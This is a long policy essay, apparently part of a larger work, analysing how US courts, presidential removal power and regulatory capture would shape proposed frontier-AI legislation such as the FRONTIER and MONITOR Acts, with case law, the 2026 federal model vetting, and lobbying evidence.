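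An AI company founded in 2035 could similarly challenge a 2027 rule on safety frameworks. AI changes so quickly that the evidence behind the rule might look badly outdated by then. The regulator could protect itself by updating its rules often, but each update would allow new lawsuits. Congress can avoid late challenges by setting a short deadline that applies to everyone, as the Clean Air Act does by requiring most challenges within 60 days. The part of the July bill that creates the rulemaking powers has no such deadline.

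*SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) limits how an agency can punish. The Securities and Exchange Commission had fined a hedge-fund manager $300,000 for fraud after a hearing before one of its own judges. The Supreme Court held that the Constitution entitled him to a jury, because the case closely resembled an ordinary lawsuit for fraud.

The FRONTIER Act would largely avoid this problem. The Attorney General would have to sue for civil penalties in court, where the developer could ask for a jury. The jury might decide whether the developer had kept serving its model after an order to stop, but the bill bars anyone from contesting the validity of a final order in a penalty case. A developer that believed an order was unlawful would therefore need to challenge it directly, and ignoring the order and arguing about it later would be very risky.

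### Is a licence to release a model a limit on speech?

Free-speech law is especially strict about prior restraints, which are rules that require people to get the government's permission before they publish something. A developer could argue that the MONITOR Act's approval requirement is a prior restraint.

Some precedent supports treating software as speech. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program, and the government said he needed an export licence. A panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled in 1999 that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint on source code. The full court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the court ruled. The Sixth Circuit also held, in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), that the First Amendment protects source code.

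The argument for treating a model's weights as speech is weaker than the one for source code. Programmers read source code to learn how a program works, but nobody can read billions of weights that way. Courts have also given the government more freedom to regulate what code does than what it expresses. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court agreed that a program for copying DVDs contained speech but upheld an order against posting it.

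The model's answers are closer to ordinary speech, and users have some right to receive information. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's words were protected speech, but that ruling does not settle the question for other courts. An order against a model for carrying out cyberattacks should be fairly easy to defend. Restricting one because it explains how to make a virus is closer to censorship, although the danger would be a strong justification. The FRONTIER Act is easier to defend because it excludes information that people can already find elsewhere in a similar form.

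If courts treated releasing an AI model as protected speech, the regulator's procedure would matter as much as the danger. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) concerned a state board that approved films before cinemas could show them. The Supreme Court required such a board to decide quickly, prove its case and provide for a prompt ruling by a judge. The FRONTIER Act could fail that test because it gives developers no ordinary right to sue for 45 days. The bill lets a developer go to court sooner to claim that the emergency power itself is unconstitutional. It is less clear whether this exception covers a claim that a particular order violates the developer's free speech, and Congress would be wise to say that it does.

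### Have judges taken over technical choices?

In her *Loper Bright* dissent, Kagan warned that judges would now decide technical questions they aren't trained to answer, such as when a chain of amino acids counts as a "protein" under the drug laws. The majority's defenders reply that the meaning of a statute is a legal question, and that *Chevron* let presidents change the law without asking Congress.

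Both sides can find support in the imagined lawsuit. Judges are well equipped to decide whether "imminent" refers to the risk or the harm, which is a question about the reach of government power. Whether computation used to create training data counts as part of a "training run" is much more like the question about proteins, because a judge would have to learn how developers make models, probably from experts paid by each side. The Under Secretary could offer a careful interpretation for the judge to weigh under *Skidmore*, but the judge would not have to accept it.

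Judges can still intervene in technical matters under a restrained standard of review. In *Ohio v. EPA*, decided the day before *Loper Bright*, the Court blocked an air-pollution rule by 5 votes to 4 because the agency had probably not explained it well enough. The original opinion mistakenly referred five times to nitrous oxide (laughing gas) instead of nitrogen oxides. The majority applied *State Farm*, so *Chevron* would not have helped the agency.

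Kent Barnett and Christopher Walker studied more than 1,500 agency interpretations that federal appeals courts reviewed from 2003 to 2013, when *Chevron* was still in force. Agencies won 77% of the time when the court applied *Chevron*, 56% when it applied *Skidmore* and 39% when it gave no deference. Part of the gap is probably due to differences between the cases, since a judge who found an agency's reading implausible had reason to choose a less deferential test. The end of *Chevron* should therefore lower agencies' win rate by less than those figures suggest.

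Six months after *Loper Bright*, the Congressional Research Service called the ruling's effect on how often agencies win in court an open question. It expected the change to affect the lower courts most, because the Supreme Court had not deferred under *Chevron* since 2016. Courts might limit agencies' losses by giving more weight to agencies' views under *Skidmore*, or by finding more often that Congress had delegated a choice to the agency.

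Agencies have won some important cases since then. In March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld, 7 to 2, a rule that treated some kits for home-made guns as firearms. The next month it ruled unanimously for the FDA, which had refused to authorize flavoured liquids for e-cigarettes. The manufacturers complained that the agency had changed its mind about what evidence they needed. An AI regulator that refused a licence would face the same complaint, so the ruling is encouraging for approval regulation. But the government lost cases over broadband rules in January 2025 and tariffs in 2026.

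These prominent cases can't show how often agencies win. Even a full count would be hard to compare with the earlier figures, because the second Trump administration stopped defending many of the rules it inherited, and because agencies can choose safer interpretations now that they expect less deference.

The broadband case shows that the change can also make rules more stable. The Federal Communications Commission had repeatedly reversed itself on whether internet providers must treat all traffic equally, usually after a new president took office. The Sixth Circuit ended the reversals by ruling that the statute had one best meaning and that the commission's latest rules conflicted with it. AI companies would benefit from similar stability, since an emergency power whose meaning changed every four years would be hard to plan around.

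A court's reading of a statute stays fixed when the technology changes. If judges decided in 2028 which computation counts as training, their answer would still bind the regulator after developers had moved to different methods. Congress could prevent this by telling the Under Secretary to define training by rule and to revise the definition as methods change. Congress could still define words like "imminent" itself, since their meaning should not depend on the state of the technology.

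## Can an American AI regulator be independent of the president?

The 2026 bills would let the Commerce Secretary, whom the president can fire at any time, halt a model. Until June 2026, Congress could instead have put AI regulation under a commission whose members the president could not fire at will, as it had done for nuclear power, consumer products and unfair trade.

### How independence worked

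The FTC, which Congress created in 1914, shows how the arrangement worked. Its five commissioners needed Senate approval and served seven-year terms, and no more than three could belong to the same party. The terms were staggered, so a president could fill about three of the five seats in four years as terms expired. Before a commissioner's term ended, the president could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and not for disagreeing with the president.

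In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt fired William Humphrey, a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) with about five years left to serve, without giving any of the reasons the law allowed. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the estate. It reasoned that the FTC did not exercise the president's power, because its work was closer to that of a legislature or a court. James Landis, the champion of expert agencies, was delighted. Over the following decades, Congress created many more independent commissions.

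Humphrey was not a technical expert. Justice Gorsuch recounts in a concurring opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) that Humphrey got his FTC seat after a failed Senate campaign, largely through party loyalty, and had close ties to timber companies that the agency had investigated. A rule against removal protects whoever holds the post, so an agency's expertise still depends on who is appointed.

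### The two rulings of June 2026

In March 2025, President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against her and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

Chief Justice Roberts began with the Constitution, which gives executive power to a single president. No president can enforce every law alone, so officials use that power on the president's behalf. Roberts argued that voters can't fairly hold a president responsible for what those officials do if the president can't dismiss them. He cited the First Congress, which in 1789 treated dismissing department heads as the president's own power. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them in court, and the majority counted all of this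 as executive work.

Roberts also denied that independence had kept politics out of the agencies. He thought commissioners free of the president tended to depend more on Congress, and cited in support a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, now one of the dissenting Justices.

Justice Sotomayor replied in dissent that the Constitution doesn't mention removal, and that Congress and more than a dozen presidents had relied on *Humphrey's Executor* in building much of the government. She warned that a president could now use these agencies to hurt enemies and benefit allies. A president can also get around a rule on party balance by firing everyone from the other party. By the day of the ruling, the FTC had only two commissioners left.

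The Court treated the Federal Reserve differently. In August 2025 Trump tried to fire Lisa Cook, one of its governors, over an allegation, which she denied, that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office. In *Trump v. Cook*, also decided on June 29, the Court voted 5 to 4 to leave her in office while her lawsuit continued. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains that the law entitled her to notice of the charges and a chance to answer them. The majority also upheld the governors' protection from removal, because the Federal Reserve continues a tradition that began with the First Bank of the United States in 1791.

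Only Roberts and Justice Kavanaugh were in both majorities. Justice Barrett, who had joined the *Slaughter* majority, saw a "serious tension" between the two rulings. Justice Thomas went further and argued that the president may remove executive officers, including Cook, at will (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*).

### What Congress could still build

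An AI commission that wrote rules for developers, licensed their models or ordered them to stop would be exercising executive power, so the president could fire its members at any time, even if Congress gave them long terms. The president would have less control over a self-regulator modelled on FINRA, but not over the public agency supervising it.

The Federal Reserve exception is unlikely to help an AI regulator. The Congressional Research Service suggests that courts will look for founding-era parallels when they consider other agencies, and no office of the 1790s did anything much like testing AI models. Congress might give the job to the Federal Reserve, but Sotomayor asked what would happen to the Fed's protection if Congress added new functions, and the majority did not answer.

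Congress can still set a commission's voting rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) mentions quorums and supermajorities as possible substitutes for removal protections. If an AI commission had three members from the president's party and two from the other, and needed four votes to halt a model, at least one member of the minority party would have to agree. The president could fire both minority members, but the remaining three would then be too few to halt a model.

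Requiring four votes for an emergency order would protect a company from a partisan order, but it would not protect the public if the president wanted no orders at all, because firing two members would disable the emergency power. Under a licensing law such as the MONITOR Act, if approvals also needed four votes, the same firings would instead prevent any company from releasing a new model until the president filled the seats.

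Congress could also separate testing from deciding. Roberts left room for independent bodies that help Congress by investigating and reporting. The Government Accountability Office already does this, and the president can't fire its head. A similar office could run the virus trial and publish a ratio of 3, while an official whom the president could fire decided whether to suspend the model. The president could overrule the testers but could not punish them for the result or keep it secret. Experts would assess the risk, and an official accountable to voters through the president would set the risk tolerance. The main weakness is that the office would probably need the Justice Department's help if a developer refused to hand over a model.

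The Court also left open whether Congress can protect the judges of specialized courts, such as the Tax Court, from being fired by the president. Such a court for AI could quickly review orders against developers but could not issue them. The ruling does not affect state regulators, because the president has never had the power to fire them. That makes it more important that the latest versions of all three main bills leave stronger state laws in place.

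### The case for and against presidential control

Roberts argues that when the president can remove officials at will, people know whom to blame when the government uses its power badly, and whom to vote out. This argument has some force for AI. Suppose voters elect a president who promised to keep dangerous models off the market, but a commission appointed by the previous president refuses to tighten the ratio of two for another three years. The commissioners' expertise would not entitle them to overrule the voters on how much risk to accept. A president can also coordinate the regulator with the armed forces and intelligence agencies, and a single official can act faster than a commission.

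A president can also use the regulator to reward or punish particular companies. Gorsuch, who agreed with the ruling, describes this danger in his concurrence. He wrote that a business that has fallen out with the White House might survive an investigation by one agency, but that the president can now direct several agencies against it. His examples include the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, who in 2025 objected to a television host's remarks and hinted at trouble for broadcasters that did not act.

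A Commerce Secretary could favour a friendly company without changing the rules, by accepting its trial of 100 people and rejecting a rival's trial of the same size as too small. The president might never have to fire anyone, because officials who know they could lose their jobs can often guess what the president wants.

Control by the president may also make policy less stable. Gibson Dunn expects larger swings between administrations (*Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*, 2026). An AI company that spends years building data centres could find that a model acceptable to one president is unacceptable to the next.

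Presidential control is easier to defend for general rules than for decisions about a single company. Voters can judge a president who raises the ratio to 3 for everyone, at least if the rule is public, but they can hardly judge one who quietly helps a single company get a licence. A statute could therefore let the president's appointees set policy in published rules and require them to apply those rules in every case.

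### How the administration vetted models in 2026

The Trump administration tried this arrangement early, without a statute. In June 2026 the president signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top AI models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes what followed as licensing in practice.

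On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, including Fable 5. Both returned on July 1, two days after the *Slaughter* ruling. OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model because the government asked it to.

On October 4 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. He had met the leaders of the largest AI companies the week before, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the force was to consult the companies, consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations and operators of critical infrastructure.

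The Information reported in November that, a month later, the administration was still refusing to release information about the testing framework. In early December, the White House said that AI companies would hire outside safety auditors by December 31. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX also set January dates for control standards and board reviews.

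The table applies the test of accountability to the order against Anthropic and, for comparison, to an emergency order under the July FRONTIER Act.

| | Order against Anthropic, June 2026 | Emergency order under the July FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | Commerce Department | Commerce Secretary |
| By what published standard? | No public test of how dangerous a model must be | "Imminent catastrophic risk", as defined in the act |
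| With what reasons? | National security; Anthropic said it had seen almost none of the evidence | Written finding; the developer can see the information behind it |
| With what appeal? | Very limited review in court | A hearing, then a federal court once the order is final |

The June order does best on the first question because the Commerce Secretary answers to Trump, so voters know whom to hold responsible. But they can't easily judge the decision without knowing what the models could do or what level of danger the government would tolerate. Roberts's argument depends on voters being able to tell good decisions from bad ones, and secrecy makes that much harder.

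The order's biggest weakness was the limited scope for appeal. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the ordinary rules on judicial review, so Anthropic could not simply have argued, as in *State Farm*, that the department had ignored a milder remedy. It could have claimed that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but the models were back within three weeks, probably before a court would have decided the case. OpenAI had even less to challenge, because it had agreed to a request.

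Without a published standard, outsiders can't tell whether politics influenced the treatment of Anthropic. The company was in a dispute with the administration and said that rival models could do the same things as Fable 5, but OpenAI also had to hold a model back. Anthropic received an order and OpenAI a request, perhaps because Anthropic's models were more dangerous, because the administration trusted OpenAI more, or because OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic. Without a standard, honest officials also can't show that they treated the two companies alike.

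### The administration's case and its critics

The administration defends its approach by citing national security and competition with China. In November Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. Later that month he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. Vetting models case by case fits both statements, because it lets the government stop a particular model without setting up a permanent regulator for all of them.

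Speed is the best argument for this approach. The government acted against Fable 5 within days of its launch, and the SI Force obtained a promise of outside audits in about two months, while none of the bills in Congress became law. The government also has good reasons to keep some evidence secret, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into computers could help criminals. But that doesn't explain why the framework itself must be secret. The government could tell companies what level of danger would make it intervene without revealing how to attack anyone.

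Critics disagree about what should replace the present system. On the free-market side, *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* rejects approval before release, while the MONITOR Act, from the Democratic senator Adam Schiff, would keep the approval requirement and give it a basis in law. Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, have also pressed the task force directly, urging Clayton in a letter to take a comprehensive approach to AI safety and cyber threats (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*). A letter is a weak form of oversight because no statute sets out what the SI Force must do.

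The agreement on auditors is also fragile. If a company hires a lenient auditor, or none, it breaks a promise to the White House but not a law. The companies know that the Commerce Department can use export controls against them, so the promise may be less voluntary than it looks. But a later president could abandon the arrangement without asking Congress.

### What could replace protection from removal

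Even if Congress can't stop a president from firing the regulator, it can make the regulator harder to misuse. The FRONTIER Act leaves room for such protections in the post of Under Secretary for AI Security, who would write the rules and license the IVOs. The Commerce Secretary would fill the post alone, according to the July summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). The bill's text creates the post in a single line among the definitions, sets no term of office and requires no technical qualifications.

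#### Senate confirmation

The Senate confirms the Commerce Department's other under secretaries, including the one who runs export controls. Requiring a Senate vote on this one too would let senators question a nominee in public about ties to AI companies and reject someone unqualified. Confirmation would also take time, and the bill gives the Under Secretary only 180 days to write most of the rules. Since September 2025 the Senate has been able to confirm lower-ranking nominees in large batches, which reduces the delay and the scrutiny.

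Senate confirmation is also a check on a person for a particular job. Clayton's confirmation hearing in July was for the intelligence post, and Trump put him in charge of the SI Force three months later. After a confirmed official leaves, a president can often install an acting replacement for months.

The Constitution lets a department head appoint only "inferior" officers, who work under someone the Senate has confirmed. In *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025), the Supreme Court held that the members of a health task force were inferior officers because the Health Secretary could fire them at will and block their recommendations. The Under Secretary would probably be an inferior officer for the same reasons. But if Congress shielded the Under Secretary from the Commerce Secretary's control, a court would be more likely to require Senate confirmation. The Under Secretary would then resemble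 the agency heads in *Slaughter*, whom the president can fire.

The Court has not said whether Congress may still protect inferior officers from removal. This may matter little for the Under Secretary, because a president who could not fire the official directly could tell the Commerce Secretary to do it.

#### Career staff

Civil-service law makes it hard to fire most of the scientists who would test models. *Slaughter* left that protection in place but may have weakened it. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, called the majority's language "exceptionally broad" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) and thought it could give Trump direct control over nearly all federal employees. The administration has also used the law's exception for jobs that influence policy. Gorsuch cites a 2026 rule that applies the exception to tens of thousands more positions, and the staff of an AI regulator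 could easily be among them.

Congress could protect the scientists' work even if it can't fully protect their jobs. It could require them to sign their technical assessment and the regulator to publish it, whatever the Under Secretary decides. The FDA offers a precedent. After it approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, its published files showed that its own statisticians had found the evidence inadequate, so outsiders could see that the agency's leaders had overruled staff.

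#### Fee funding

An agency funded by fees depends less on Congress's annual budget, though it may come to depend on the companies that pay them. The July bill would raise very little this way, since its fees cover only the cost of the register of large developers.

Fees offer even less protection against a president, who can appoint an agency head who doesn't want to spend the money. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve instead of the annual budget, and the Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in 2024. In February 2025, the bureau's acting director, a Trump appointee, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter.

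#### Published reasons

A duty to explain decisions can expose favouritism if someone can compare the explanation with the evidence. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), an earlier Commerce Secretary wanted to add a citizenship question to the census and said it would help enforce voting rights. The Supreme Court found that this reason did not match the record and sent the decision back. A Commerce Secretary who halted one company's model and spared another would also have to give a reason that matched the record.

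Congress could also require disclosure of the president's influence on the regulator. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to put the drafts of many rules it sends for White House review in a public file, along with the written comments it receives. An AI law could require the same for any White House message about a particular company's model. The president could still give instructions, but voters and rival companies could read them. This kind of rule has a good chance of surviving in court. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general procedures for agencies.

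#### Courts

*Slaughter* left courts' power to review agency decisions intact. A president can fire a Commerce Secretary who refuses to halt a rival's model, but the next Secretary still has to find an imminent catastrophic risk and defend that finding before a judge.

Judicial review protects a company from punishment much better than it protects the public from favours to companies. A developer whose dangerous model the Secretary has spared has no reason to sue, and a citizen probably can't. For the courts to check favours too, Congress would have to let someone else challenge the decision, such as a rival developer the Secretary had treated more strictly.

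## Would AI companies capture the regulator?

A company won't sue the regulator for treating it too gently, so the courts offer little protection against favours. A president might arrange such favours, but AI companies could also win them directly from the agency through lobbying, job offers or knowing more about the models than anyone in government.

### Stigler's theory and a stricter test

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. The state can subsidize an industry, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products and fix prices. Stigler thought established companies would often prefer a barrier against newcomers to cash subsidies, because newcomers would claim a share of the subsidies. The Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, had not let any new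 major airline start since the board's creation in 1938.

Industries can capture their regulators because a small group with a lot at stake organizes more easily than a large public. Suppose a rule is worth $200 million a year to each of five AI companies and costs each of 130 million households $10 a year in higher prices. The public loses $1.3 billion a year, which is more than the $1 billion the companies gain. But no household will give up an afternoon to fight over $10, while each company could sensibly spend millions to defend the rule.

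Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States allowed heavier trucks where more farmers owned trucks, where railways carried freight over longer distances and so faced less competition from trucks, and where the roads were better. The pattern fits a contest between interest groups, but a legislator who only wanted to protect the roads would also have set stricter limits where the roads were poor.

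Carpenter and Moss (2014) argue in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that anyone who alleges capture should offer an account of the public interest that others can challenge, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interests, and show that the industry deliberately caused a good part of the change. Showing that a company benefits from a rule isn't enough, since a good rule may benefit companies too.

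They also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or a completely new agency, from weak capture, where industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation but doesn't eliminate them. An AI regulator that missed a tenth of dangerous models because it trusted companies too much might be weakly captured and still well worth having.

The test is hard to apply because it depends on knowing what policy would have served the public, as Engstrom (2013) points out. Carpenter has suggested in ProMarket using the statute's purpose as the measure. That would help little with the July FRONTIER Act, which directs verifiers to assess whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A captured official and an honest one who valued the benefits highly could reach the same decision.

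People's judgments of capture are also unreliable. *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application* (2022) examined 41 FDA rules and guidance documents and found that groups involved in the same decision disagreed about whether industry had captured it, even when they defined capture the same way. Groups that did not get what they wanted were more likely to say that industry had captured the decision.

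### How influence would reach an AI regulator

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct study of regulatory capture in AI. It draws on 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with policy experts, none of whom then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Most did not think companies had captured American AI policy, but many worried about how much influence the industry had.

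| Channel of influence | Interviews that identified it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, such as which dangers officials discuss | 15 |
| Lobbying and other advocacy | 13 |
| Influence over academic research, for instance through funding | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| The status of company executives and engineers | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Most of the experts feared that capture would produce weak rules or none, whereas Stigler had worried about rules that shut out competitors. The sample was small and not random. The interviews recorded opinions about influence and did not measure its effects, and they took place before any of the 2026 bills existed.

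Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked for capture in news coverage instead. They listed 27 patterns and found 249 instances in 100 articles about the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits. The most common patterns included companies' claims that regulation stifles innovation. This is good evidence that companies try to influence policy, but by Carpenter and Moss's standard it doesn't show that they succeeded, or that the resulting policy was bad.

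An AI regulator would depend on companies for data even if nobody lobbied it. In the virus trial, a developer could run five small trials with slightly different instructions and accurately report only the one with the lowest ratio. The regulator could prevent this by making companies register each trial before it starts, as drug companies must do for many of theirs. But it would still need some of the industry's knowledge. *Regulatory capture and quality* describes a model in which complete immunity from capture is not ideal, because companies then supply less information.

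AI companies could also influence the regulator through the prospect of jobs. An official who hopes to join Anthropic or OpenAI next year has a reason not to annoy them, but may also want to impress them by being good at the work. Research on other agencies supports both ideas. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. Ed deHaan and colleagues followed 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission and found in 2015 that the prospect of a private job generally went with tougher enforcement. The patent result is more worrying for AI, because a future employer can probably judge a lawyer's skill from a hard-fought case, whereas a model evaluator's best work might stay confidential.

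A shared outlook is harder to detect. Officials and company staff may have studied together, and may attend the same conferences and admire the same researchers. One expert told Wei and colleagues that executives who opposed regulation often dismissed outside experts as out of date. An official who came to share that view might favour the companies without expecting any reward. The public would be no safer, even though this would not clearly count as capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition, which requires intent on the industry's part.

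Safety rules can also help large companies because they cost small ones a larger share of their revenue. If verification cost $20 million a year, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a company earning $20 billion and 20% for one earning $100 million. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports that the economist Sam Peltzman accepts that drug-safety rules may do good on balance but notes that established firms can bear their costs far more easily. The July FRONTIER Act largely avoids this problem by requiring verifiers only for very large developers.

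### What the companies spent in 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying from July to September 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). That is at least half of CAISI's annual funding. Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta spent another $5.9 million. In the first half of the year, Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million and OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, according to Financial Times figures in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Both companies lobby on many subjects besides AI.

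Election spending was much larger. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and similar groups before the midterms. Super PACs can spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not coordinate with candidates.

Money linked to AI companies supported opposing sides. *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, New York Post, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave that sum to Public First Action, which backs AI regulation. Leading the Future, a network with large donors linked to OpenAI, opposed candidates such as Alex Bores, who had written an AI bill in New York's legislature. An Intercept analysis, summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), found that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including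 $21.3 million for or against Bores, who lost.

AI companies may have more influence after Congress passes a law than before. Money can't guarantee victory when voters are paying attention. Most Republicans whom AI super PACs supported in the general election lost, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). But few voters will follow a rule on what counts as a "substantial modification" of a model. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) examined more than 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 public comments, and found that business comments influenced the final rules and other comments did not.

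### User fees and deadlines at the FDA

Since 1992, drug companies have paid the FDA fees to review their applications. The fees now cover roughly two-thirds of the agency's budget for human drugs. In return, the FDA agreed to target dates for its decisions. It negotiates new terms with the industry every five years.

In a 2008 study in the New England Journal of Medicine, Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that approvals bunched up just before these deadlines. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later getting the FDA's most serious type of warning. Withdrawals are rare, so the 5.5 figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8.

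FDA officials replied that the data contained errors and that their own analysis did not support the conclusion. The researchers corrected the data but stood by their main finding. In 2012 Carpenter and three other colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline, this time using a wider range of safety measures. The deadlines may not fully explain the difference, because difficult applications probably take longer to review and may involve riskier drugs.

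The evidence suggests that hurried decisions can be dangerous, but it doesn't show that fees bought approvals. It also isn't clear that the public lost overall. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster approval had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs that the FDA later withdrew had led to the loss of at most 56,000.

The July FRONTIER Act's fees would pay only for a register of developers, so they would give the companies little leverage. The planned release date is more worrying, because a company could release its model if the Commerce Department had not decided by then. A company could submit a complicated model shortly before that date and leave officials little time to understand it. Congress could instead set a deadline that runs from the day the department has all the test results it needs.

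### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' own employees do much of the work of certifying aircraft. At Boeing, about 1,500 employees did this work, supervised by an FAA office with roughly 40 staff. Boeing's 737 MAX had new software that could automatically push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Faulty readings triggered the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

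Boeing had made the software much more powerful during development. The FAA officials responsible for pilot training did not learn of the change, and they agreed that the pilots' manual did not need to mention the software. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its employees had deceived them and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge.

The House Transportation Committee's 2020 investigation found problems beyond those two employees. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of respondents who did certification work reported undue pressure. FAA managers had also sided with Boeing against their own technical experts on other safety issues. Less than four weeks before the first crash, a law the industry had lobbied for gave manufacturers more control over delegated work.

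In 2020, an expert committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary still defended delegation as an effective part of certification. Congress kept the system but required the FAA to approve the employees who do the work, and prohibited manufacturers from interfering with them. This seems reasonable, since the FAA could hardly have hired enough engineers to replace all of Boeing's.

An IVO would be more independent than Boeing's certifiers because its staff would not work for the developer. But it could make the same mistake if a developer increased a model's capabilities after the main tests and described the change as minor. A regulator with no testers of its own would probably miss the change too.

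### When companies ask for regulation

AI companies sometimes ask for stricter rules. In November 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked Congress for mandatory outside testing and a government power to block risky training. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all pleaded on the same day for strict limits. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture".

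Sacks had made a more specific complaint in October about the bill Anthropic was circulating in Congress. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Sacks wrote that this would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks prefers product liability to an approval regime.

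Critics who want more regulation share some of these suspicions. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic is winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and objects to letting the industry police itself, even if Amodei's concern is genuine. In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) also supports regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

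The companies' defenders can answer that regulation adds little to existing barriers. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed said the idea "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator, but it says that technology companies have rarely lobbied for regulatory barriers against competitors in recent decades. Sacks also has an interest, since venture capitalists profit from start-ups that a low threshold might burden.

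Sacks is right that a fixed threshold of 10²⁵ operations would catch more companies as computation got cheaper. But better algorithms also let developers build dangerous models with less computation, so someone could sincerely support a low threshold for safety reasons. Congress could exempt most start-ups by adding minimum levels of revenue and spending, as the FRONTIER Act does for its upper tiers. A company that opposed this exemption without giving a safety reason would look self-interested.

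A company's private lobbying also helps show whether its public support for regulation is sincere. Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. Anthropic's October draft would have let the government block only models that posed an imminent and very severe risk, while Amodei asked for much broader powers in his November essay. The company may have changed its mind, or it may have limited the draft to what it thought could pass. If its lobbyists now seek those broader powers in the text of the bills, that will be better evidence of sincerity than the essay.

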